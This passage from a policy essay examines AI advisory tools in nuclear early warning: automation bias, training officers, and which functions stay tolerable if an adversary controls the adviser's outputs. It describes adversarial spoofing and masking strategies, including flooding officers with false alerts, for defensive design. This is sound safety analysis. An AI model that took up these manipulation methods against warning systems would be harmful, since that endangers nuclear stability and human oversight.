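The procedure would therefore protect better if the officer's first judgement stayed on record and went up the chain of command with the final one. Suppose an officer rates the sensor data as "no confidence", sees the adviser's alert and changes the rating to "medium". A commander would need both ratings to know that the advice had made the difference and to ask what, apart from the alert, had changed the officer's mind.

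Assessing a detection unaided first takes time. The officer in the earlier illustration needed 120 seconds to do this, which would leave about one of the three minutes available before the confidence report. The adviser would then save no time. A quicker first impression would leave more time, but it would be less reliable and easier to abandon.

Designers can also make people stop and think before they accept advice, for example with a compulsory pause or question. Mishra and colleagues report that in earlier research this method, called cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance but required more effort. A pause alone is a weak measure. In their own study, the software made every participant look at each car for at least 20 seconds, and people still followed about 60 per cent of the wrong advice. The study did not test a version without the pause, so the pause may have helped somewhat. For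 a warning officer, a 20-second pause would use up a ninth of the time before the first report.

A prompt that appears with an alert does nothing against masking, so the officer would also need frequent reminders to inspect the sensor data. A 20-second look every three minutes would take up 11 per cent of the shift, and crews might soon do it mechanically.

### Training officers to expect failure

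The simplest form of training is to tell people about automation bias. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach for people who oversee high-risk systems, though it does not cover military systems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that developers must enable these overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on AI. They object that a duty of awareness does not adequately address the causes of the bias that lie in design, motivation and the organisation of work. Skitka's cockpit experiments support their doubts, since training about the bias helped participants resist false instructions but did not help them when alerts were missing.

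Professional experience offers partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The supposed AI was right on the first ten, which established its credibility, and wrong on 12 of the other 40. The most experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when it was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. Decades of practice may therefore make an officer much harder to mislead, but an advisory system with a good record could still mislead them often.

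Practice with an adviser that fails is more promising. In the thesis on nuclear crises, one earlier false alarm removed the effect of the next. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with 126 people, who received feedback after each practice task and learned whether the AI's confidence scores were too high or too low. This time 74 per cent recognised the overconfident AI, up from 26 per cent. They misused it less, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, so their results were no better overall. They had good reason to distrust the scores, but they also came to distrust the predictions, which were as accurate as before.

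The feedback would be hard to reproduce in nuclear warning. Crews can learn afterwards whether an alert about a test or a regional missile was correct, but they have no real nuclear attacks to learn from. Exercises would have to simulate both the attacks and the adviser's failures.

Nobody has measured how long the benefit would last in a warning crew. In the study of misleading explanations, Fan and colleagues found that trust gradually fell as people kept noticing deception, but it recovered during runs of honest explanations. Most of an officer's experience would resemble those honest runs. If a crew worked 15 shifts between exercises and saw at least six missiles on each, the adviser could be right 90 times in a row before anyone saw it fail again. This is a reason to hold short, frequent exercises rather than rely on one demonstration in initial training.

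Stated distrust is also a poor test of whether training has worked. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Trainers would have to record what officers report when the adviser is wrong, because officers' questionnaire answers may be falsely reassuring.

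Whether training carries over to unfamiliar failures is even less certain. Participants in the thesis were tested only on the kind of error they had already seen. Warning radiologists about altered scans helped them much less with removed tumours than with added ones. A crew that has practised only against spoofing should therefore not count as trained against masking. Exercises would need to include both, with several causes for each, and without the crew knowing which to expect. Even then, trainers can stage only failures they have thought of.

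Training drills with unannounced failures should run on separate equipment to keep them off live displays, where a NORAD simulation appeared in November 1979. But crews who know they are using a simulator will be more suspicious than usual.

### False alerts meant to destroy trust

Training that makes officers suspicious may help an opponent who wants them to ignore a true alert. Such an opponent would cause false alerts first and would not need anyone to believe them.

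Research on warnings, following Joachim Meyer, distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means feeling safe while it is silent. In the model described earlier, spoofing makes an alarm much weaker evidence of an attack but barely weakens silence as evidence that there is none. An officer who reasoned perfectly would respond to repeated false alerts by complying less and relying on silence as much as before.

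This adjustment becomes dangerous if it outlasts the spoofing. In the earlier worked example, officers who had learned to allow for spoofing would put the probability of an attack after an alarm at only 9 per cent. If the opponent then stopped faking alerts and launched missiles, the adviser's real performance would justify 91 per cent. The opponent would not have to deceive any sensor or software, because the officers would already be discounting the adviser's warnings.

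Lu, Li and colleagues, in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, tested how inducing errors in an AI affects people's later reliance on it. They had 225 people identify birds in pictures with help from an AI that was normally 96 per cent accurate. The researchers made it fail on five of the first 16 pictures, then stopped interfering for the last ten, all of which it got right. People relied on it less in this last stage if the earlier failures had been on birds they were confident they could identify themselves. The researchers detected no effect from how far-fetched the AI's wrong answers were.

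The difference was modest, with the choice of pictures explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance. People who disagreed with the AI did not become significantly less likely to switch to its answer. Every group saw the AI fail, so the experiment can't show how much the failures reduced reliance in total. But it suggests that a spoof can do lasting damage even if officers recognise it immediately, and that recognising it may contribute to the damage.

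Professionals also lose trust after seeing errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports that clinicians dismissed alerts and that trust sometimes collapsed after an error even though the software was performing within the expected range. In their position paper, Fan and colleagues see this as a limit on attackers, because an AI's errors can no longer influence people who have stopped using it. This is reassuring if the opponent wants officers to report a false attack, but an opponent who wants them to miss a real one gains from the loss of trust.

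Repeated false alerts would be risky for the opponent as well. Each one would give engineers another chance to find and repair the weakness, and in a crisis one might provoke the response the opponent hopes to prevent. The American record also suggests that crews can keep responding to frequent false alarms. They held up to 255 Missile Display Conferences in a year without stopping the practice.

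Rules may have helped ensure that SAC's bomber crews started their engines again when the faulty-chip alarm recurred on 6 June 1980, despite NORAD's scepticism. This would have given the bombers a better chance of escaping if real missiles had been on their way.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, described a mistake that was less deliberate than the rejection of correct data that Kahn and colleagues describe. The ship's combat system worked properly and showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an attack from the air. The inquiry suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of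 the data may have played a major part.

The crew apparently misread the system without deciding to distrust it. The captain would probably have decided better if he had relied more on the system's data and less on what his crew told him. Less trust in software might have saved the two aircraft that Patriot crews shot down in 2003, but it would not have saved the airliner.

The Vincennes case is only a partial parallel to nuclear warning, for the same reasons as the Patriot cases. But a warning officer who expected an attack could likewise misread correct data as confirming a spoofed alert, or overrule an advisory system that correctly reported no launch.

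### How much trust to aim for

Suppose officers believe a fixed share of the adviser's alerts, whether true or spoofed. If they believe 70 per cent, they will accept 70 per cent of spoofed alerts and ignore 30 per cent of true ones. If training lowers the share to 30 per cent, they will accept 30 per cent of spoofed alerts and ignore 70 per cent of true ones. The two error rates always add up to 100 per cent, so changing the level of trust lowers one only by raising the other.

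Doctors who are reluctant to take advice can face this trade-off in an extreme form. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists kept a correct initial answer in 487 of the 569 cases in which the AI gave wrong advice, which means they changed it about 14 per cent of the time. They corrected a wrong initial answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases in which the AI was right, or 10 per cent. They were cautious, but in these conflicts they showed no sign of being able to tell good advice from bad. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a more general pattern in which experts tend to under-use good AI advice and novices tend to over-use poor advice.

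Officers can accept fewer false alerts and also ignore fewer true ones only if they have a way to tell them apart. Suppose a check against independent data exposes 90 per cent of spoofed alerts but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true ones. Officers who followed it would accept 10 per cent of spoofed alerts and ignore 5 per cent of true ones, which no fixed level of trust could achieve.

Training should therefore teach officers to respond to every alert, but to believe it only as far as their checks support it. Responding means opening the sensor data, calling the other command centres and recording a judgement. Officers should do this just as promptly after ten false alerts as after none. When the adviser raises no alert, they should still carry out their scheduled searches, however reliable it has been.

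Sometimes the officer will have no independent data before the first report is due and will have to rely on a default. An opponent may be able to work out that default. If crews believe unconfirmed alerts, spoofing becomes more attractive, and if they dismiss them, an opponent has more reason to launch an attack that only one sensor can detect in time. The better default depends on which error the country can survive. The United States could still retaliate after a first strike, so its officers can report no confidence in an alert that rests on the adviser alone and raise the rating when other evidence arrives. A country whose few missiles might not survive the delay would find that policy much harder to accept.

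## Which advisory functions would leave an adversarial error harmless

Training and default rules are safeguards for the times when wrong advice reaches an officer at a bad moment. Designers can instead limit machine learning to jobs where a wrong output would do little harm, even if an opponent chose it and the officer believed it.

An adversarial error is tolerable if at least one of four conditions holds:

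- **Separation:** the output cannot reach an assessment that someone has to make within minutes.
- **Verification:** the officer can check the output fully in the time available.
- **Reversal:** people will discover the error and undo it before it matters.
- **One-way error:** the output can cause only spoofing or only masking, and something limits the harm it can still do.

These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Separation fails if the output reaches the officer indirectly, for example by affecting which sensors are working. An error can be reversed only if someone notices it, and a missed launch may leave no record.

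An alert is easier to verify than the absence of one, but verifying either requires data that the opponent has not altered. General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), said that if the data are corrupted, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output is right, and concluded that a human must stay in the loop. But a human who sees only the corrupted data can't detect the error any better than the software can. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) calls for safeguards missing from Neuman's argument, namely independent sources for checking the AI's conclusions and a warning system that still works without AI.

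### Adding alerts and vetoing them

Suppose a conventional detector with fixed rules and a machine learning adviser examine the same events, and an opponent controls the adviser but cannot affect the detector. Under an add-only rule, the adviser may add alerts to the detector's but may not remove any. Under a veto-only rule, it may remove the detector's alerts but may not add its own.

| Rule | Only the detector raises an alert | Only the adviser raises an alert | What the opponent can do |
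|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | Alert | No alert | Nothing |
| Add-only | Alert | Alert | Invent an attack |
| Veto-only | No alert | No alert | Hide what the detector found |
| Adviser alone | No alert | Alert | Either |

Any rule that uses the advice lets an opponent who controls the adviser's output either spoof or mask an attack. If the advice is used at all, there is some case where changing the adviser's output changes the officer's report, even though everything else the officer knows stays the same. The officer would make only one report in that case without the adviser, so at least one output must lead to a different report. The opponent can choose that output to spoof an attack if the resulting report shows more confidence in an attack than the unaided one, or to mask an attack if it shows less.

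If the adviser could veto alerts only in situations that never occur during a real attack, it could never hide one, but a fixed rule could dismiss those events without the adviser. Similarly, if it could add alerts only in situations that never occur in peacetime, it could never cause a false alarm, but a fixed rule could raise those alerts too. Advice that never changes the report can't hide an attack or cause a false alarm, but it also can't make the report more accurate.

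At worst, masking removes the benefit of an add-only adviser. If officers miss 5 per cent of attacks with the detector alone, as in the earlier break-even example, an opponent who silences the adviser completely can raise the miss rate back to 5 per cent but no higher. The adviser can still produce false alerts, but these give the officer something to check.

A veto-only adviser may appeal to a country that fears a false warning more than a late one. It cannot create a false warning, and if it wrongly vetoes a satellite warning of a real attack, radars may still detect the missiles later. That delay may be acceptable for a country that would never launch before the enemy's warheads landed, but not for one that keeps the option of launching under attack.

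The officer must also treat the adviser as add-only, using it to add alerts but never to discount the detector's. If the display shows that the adviser did not support one of the detector's alerts, the officer may discount that alert, much as mammogram readers discounted cancers that the software had not marked. Running the adviser only on events that the detector has not flagged avoids this problem.

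### The cost in attention

Added alerts take time to check. At 20 seconds each, an officer could check nine in the three minutes before the first confidence report. If an opponent triggered 89 false alerts around one real one and the officer checked them in random order, the chance of reaching the real one in time would be 10 per cent. The opponent could thus hide an attack among false alerts even though the adviser had removed nothing.

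Designers can limit this harm by showing the detector's alerts separately and first. Capping the added alerts at three in any three minutes would limit the time lost to one minute. An opponent could still fill the cap with false alerts and delay a genuine one, but the officer would keep the detector's alerts and have two minutes to assess them. If a second crew member checked the added alerts, the first officer would not lose that minute.

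An added alert should direct the officer to a place in the sensor data but should not raise the confidence rating by itself. What the officer finds in the data should justify the report. Under this rule, however, the adviser could contribute little when a launch is so faint that only software can detect it.

### Review and training

Software that reviews stored data after a shift can look for launches that crews missed or explain why a false alert occurred. Nobody has to act on the results within minutes, so analysts can spend several days comparing them with other sources. If an opponent makes the software overlook a missed launch, the warning centre is no worse off than without the review.

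The danger comes if developers use the results to train the next version of a live adviser. An opponent who made the review label real launches as harmless could weaken software that crews rely on months later. People should therefore approve the labels before developers use them.

AI can also play the enemy in exercises. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of nuclear command, places such simulators in the lowest of three risk groups. (Hays is not the Hayes cited earlier.) That seems right if the simulators, like other drills, run on separate equipment. Instructors should still check the range of scenarios across exercises, because crews would be unprepared for any kind of attack the software never presented, and no single exercise would show the omission.

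### Maintenance and sensor health

Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among the support roles that narrow AI tools already fill in nuclear command systems. The software looks for patterns that preceded earlier equipment failures and estimates what will fail next. Its output goes to engineers, so it seems to meet the separation condition. Hays puts predictive maintenance in his lowest-risk group because he expects it to have little direct strategic effect.

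An opponent could still make the software rate a failing radar as healthy. Engineers would then postpone the repair, and the radar might fail during an attack or start producing false tracks. A false prediction of failure could also lead engineers to take a healthy radar out of service when crews need it.

An add-only rule helps here too. The software could bring an inspection forward but never postpone one, so a failing radar would still get its regular check. The rule gives up much of the expected saving, however, since one attraction of predictive maintenance is skipping unnecessary inspections. Managers could limit the harm from false predictions by never taking two sensors that cover the same area out of service together. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), by the defence research organisation CNA, is more cautious than Hays. It lists the operation and maintenance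 of nuclear forces among the areas where AI could raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on who uses it and how.

Monitoring sensor health is riskier than predicting maintenance, although Hays also puts routine monitoring of early-warning sensors in his lowest group. When an alert arrives, one of the first things the officer asks is whether the sensor is working. If software reports a fault and the officer believes it, the alert loses its value as evidence. In the earlier example, the alarm's likelihood ratio would fall from 9,900 to about 1. An officer who trusts the software would therefore disregard a working sensor after a false fault report, and would give full weight to a broken one if the software wrongly reported it as healthy.

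Faulty equipment has caused false alarms, so crews need a way to recognise it. An opponent who controls the learned software could not influence the result of a conventional test, such as having the sensor measure a source of known brightness. Learned monitoring could still help engineers schedule repairs when there is no alert. During an alert, an officer should be allowed to disregard a sensor only if it fails the conventional test.

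### Work on live sensor data

Sensor tasking means deciding where to point a satellite or radar next. Operators can point a sensor back after a bad choice, but a satellite that was pointed elsewhere while a missile's engines burned may already have missed the launch. An opponent might also draw a sensor away from the data that would expose a false alert. Using machine learning for this task becomes tolerable if conventional software guarantees a minimum search pattern and the learned component directs only the spare capacity. An opponent could then waste that capacity but not create a gap in the minimum coverage.

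False-track filtering is a veto, and officers cannot check the tracks it removes. A warning centre could limit the damage by showing officers a random sample of the removed tracks, without revealing that the filter had rejected them. If the sample were 5 per cent and officers recognised every real missile in it, the chance of finding at least one masked missile would be:

| Missiles masked | Chance that at least one is in the sample |
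|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 99% |

At the rate of false tracks that Reim reports, Northrop's software would remove 960 false tracks for every real launch and leave 240. Checking a 5 per cent sample of the removed tracks would add 48 to the officer's work, an increase of a fifth. Sampling therefore offers protection against a large attack for fairly little extra work, but it does little against a single missile, such as one meant to destroy a command centre.

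Missile classification, which labels an object as a particular kind of missile, could mistake a test for an attack or an attack for a test. Saltini and colleagues report that existing systems calculate trajectory, impact point and time to target as soon as sensors report a launch. Officers can use these calculations to check a learned label once there is enough tracking data, but there may not be enough in the first few minutes, as in the March 1980 alarm. Officers would rely on the label most during those minutes, because it would be most useful then, even though it would also be hardest to check.

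### Scores and estimates

A fused confidence score fails all four conditions when the officer bases the report on it. The score arrives during a live alert, it can shift the report in either direction, and the officer cannot check it without the separate sensor results. If those results are available, the officer can report on them directly.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence about an enemy's nuclear readiness and patrol patterns to the sensor data (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). This could help an officer who has no time to consult the intelligence separately. But NORAD used to count strategic intelligence as a separate channel. If software mixes it into the score, an officer who has also read the intelligence report may count it twice, and an opponent who controls the software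 can influence both kinds of evidence at once.

A wrong estimate of the attack's size and targets can do harm even when the attack is real. If five missiles appear as 500 aimed at American silos, the president may feel pressed to launch before losing the land-based force. If 500 appear as five, the officer may suspect a malfunction, as Petrov did. Conventional software can check the estimate by calculating where each tracked missile will land, but then the learned estimate adds little. Without that calculation, nobody can verify the estimate in time.

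### Response options

Published proposals differ most on software that summarises a crisis or suggests responses. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called better decision-support tools relatively low-risk and probably stabilising. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting thought AI in decision support could present extreme risks. NTI's paper dates from 2021, before language models were widely used, so the two groups may have had different software in mind.

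Long's paper shows how much "decision support" can cover. American presidents already have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. Long imagines putting the same pages on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then software that guesses what the president wants to know, and finally software that recommends courses of action. He thinks each step probably increases the risk.

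The risk from an opponent changes most when learned software starts to choose or word what the president reads. People can approve fixed pages in advance, but learned software could omit an officer's doubts from a summary or leave out the option to wait. The president would have to read the original reports to notice, which would take up the time the summary was meant to save.

The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* takes the opposite view. It urges the Pentagon to use AI and language models, even during acute conflict, to understand how a conflict might escalate and how adversaries might react to different American actions. Staff might have hours to test such an analysis against their own judgement in a long conventional war, but only minutes in a missile alert. A wish for speed could remove those hours even in a conventional war. General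 Cotton, quoted by TWZ, would like to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours, which would leave planners little chance to check the software's work.

The software can still help before a crisis by drafting plans that planners review at length. They could miss a harmful omission then too, but they would have time to consult other sources and colleagues who had not used the software.

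### Forecasts

A forecast that an attack may come within weeks seems to meet the separation condition, because nobody has to act on it at once. *Left of Launch*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists intelligence and "indications and warning" among its priority sectors for AI, on the grounds that they are far from any decision to launch.

The forecast can still affect that decision through the officer's prior odds. If an opponent manipulated a forecast so that it raised an officer's prior odds of an attack from 1:1,000 to 1:100, a later alarm with a likelihood ratio of 98 would bring the officer's estimate of the chance of attack to about 50 per cent instead of 9 per cent. The opponent would have made a spoofed alarm more believable weeks before any sensor raised an alert. A falsely calm forecast could lead officers to dismiss a true warning.

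Analysts have days to question a forecast, which helps protect against adversarial errors. They should compare it with sources the software has not used and write their own assessment. Warning crews should receive that assessment but not the software's score, which they would have no time to evaluate.

### The verdicts compared

The table gives the worst likely effects on warning. "Tolerable" means at least one of the four conditions holds if the warning centre keeps to the stated limit.

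| Function | Worst spoofing result | Worst masking result | Check available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review after the event | A live adviser later learns to treat harmless events as attacks | A live adviser later learns to ignore real launches | Days of human review | Tolerable if people approve the training labels |
| Crew training and simulation | A simulated attack appears on a live display | Crews never practise against a certain kind of attack | Instructors review scenarios in advance | Tolerable on separate equipment |
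| Maintenance prediction | A failing sensor stays in service and produces false tracks | A failing sensor breaks down before an attack | Regular inspections | Tolerable if it can only bring inspections forward |
| Sensor-health monitoring | A broken sensor's false alert carries full weight | The officer dismisses a real launch as a fault | Conventional test of the sensor | Tolerable for planning repairs, not during an alert |
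| Sensor tasking | A sensor looks away from data that would expose a false alert | No sensor watches the launch area | Minimum search pattern set by conventional software | Tolerable for spare capacity only |
| Second-look alerts | False alerts use up some of the officer's time | The officer loses the adviser's help but keeps the detector's | Original sensor data | Tolerable with a cap and no direct effect on confidence |
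| False-track filtering | A false track looks credible because it passed the filter | A real launch disappears | Random samples, later radar data | Not tolerable where early warning matters |
| Missile classification | A test looks like an attack | An attack looks like a test | Trajectory calculation, perhaps too late | Not tolerable for the first report |
| Fused confidence scores | One deceived sensor produces a high score | A low score outweighs a correct detection | Separate sensor results | Not tolerable as the basis for a report |
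| Attack size and targets | A small or imaginary attack looks like a disarming strike | A large attack looks small enough to be an error | Conventional impact calculation | Not tolerable without that calculation |
| Summaries and response options | The summary omits reasons for doubt | The summary omits a true warning | Original reports, if there is time | Tolerable for plans reviewed in advance, not in a live alert |
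| Longer-term forecasts | A weak alert becomes convincing | Officers dismiss a true alert | Days of independent analysis | Tolerable if crews receive only the analysts' own assessment |

### Less obvious routes to harm

Message routing is not in the table, but it can also affect warning. Neuman told the symposium covered by TWZ that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to nuclear forces. If similar software routed messages between warning centres, an error could delay an officer's report or cut off a command centre that held contrary evidence. Hays puts automated routing in his middle risk group partly because it might accidentally isolate command posts. Any learned routing system should therefore have no control over fixed direct links like those that showed the 1979 attack warning was false.

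Long suggests that AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own, could keep cryptographic keys and software up to date. He considers such support work low-risk. That may be true of accidents, which people can usually repair. But even an agent doing clerical work could give an opponent access to the data that officers use to check the advisory system, if it has permission to change keys and programs on warning computers.

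Shanahan worries about software outside nuclear command, including computer vision in Project Maven (a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse surveillance data) and language models that staff use to define a problem before analysing it. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would let an officer avoid treating two reports as independent when both relied on the same model, but it would not reveal whether an opponent had influenced the output.

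Machine learning used far from live warning can still do other damage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes modelling warhead ageing as less risky than early warning, but notes that an insecure model could leak technical data about nuclear weapons.

### Where published proposals draw the line

The most permissive proposals would accept almost every function in the table. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, argues that AI "has to be throughout" nuclear command and will greatly benefit early warning. He would exclude it from the decision to use nuclear weapons. That limit would prevent software from ordering a launch but allow all the outputs that can mislead the people who inform the president.

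Long reaches a permissive conclusion about warning for a different reason. He thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the risk from the existing, partly automated system. The comparison is sensible and may well hold for accidents, although he offers no error rates to support it. But it leaves out suppressed alerts, and an opponent who has found a weakness can cause errors far more often than testing would suggest.

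Other proposals come closer to the verdicts in the table. Hays puts automated threat assessment by opaque or unverified models in his highest risk group. He rates the automatic sorting of information in command centres as a medium risk, because it could bias how leaders see a conflict. For live missile data that rating seems too low, since sorting can determine whether an officer sees a launch. The Federation of American Scientists lists anomaly detection and imagery sorting among the lower-risk uses that deserve early experiments. But a warning officer, unlike an analyst of satellite photographs, cannot return to neglected data the next day.

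Much of this disagreement arises because Hays ranks functions by how serious the strategic consequences of a failure could be, while the four conditions test whether someone can prevent those consequences after an opponent has caused the failure. Radar maintenance can look safe by Hays's measure and still need a rule against postponing inspections. A second-look alert concerns a possible nuclear attack, but it can do little harm if the display limits it properly.

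The likely adoption of AI is less reassuring than most of the proposals. Saltini and colleagues expect its main roles in American nuclear command to be strategic warning and decision support, which include most of the functions that fail the conditions. This is an inference from public documents, but it fits the military's stated wish for speed. It suggests that demand for AI is greatest in the functions where errors are hardest to contain.

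A numerical safety limit could complement a list of acceptable functions. An essay at War on the Rocks proposes a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch. Saltini, in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision making systems*, also calls for thresholds that AI must meet before states integrate it. Such limits could expose unreliable software, but they are harder to apply to deliberate attacks, whose frequency nobody can estimate. For each function, reviewers could instead assume that the opponent controls the output and ask what the officer would still know.

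An advisory function that is harmless at first may become dangerous after the software enters service. The Federation of American Scientists recommends "firebreaks" so that tools approved for support work cannot move into riskier roles without new tests and authorisation. For example, a commander whose crew has too many events to examine might tell them to look first at those with second-look alerts, and later to hide the rest. The same software would still only advise, but an error that left a launch unflagged could now hide it from the crew.
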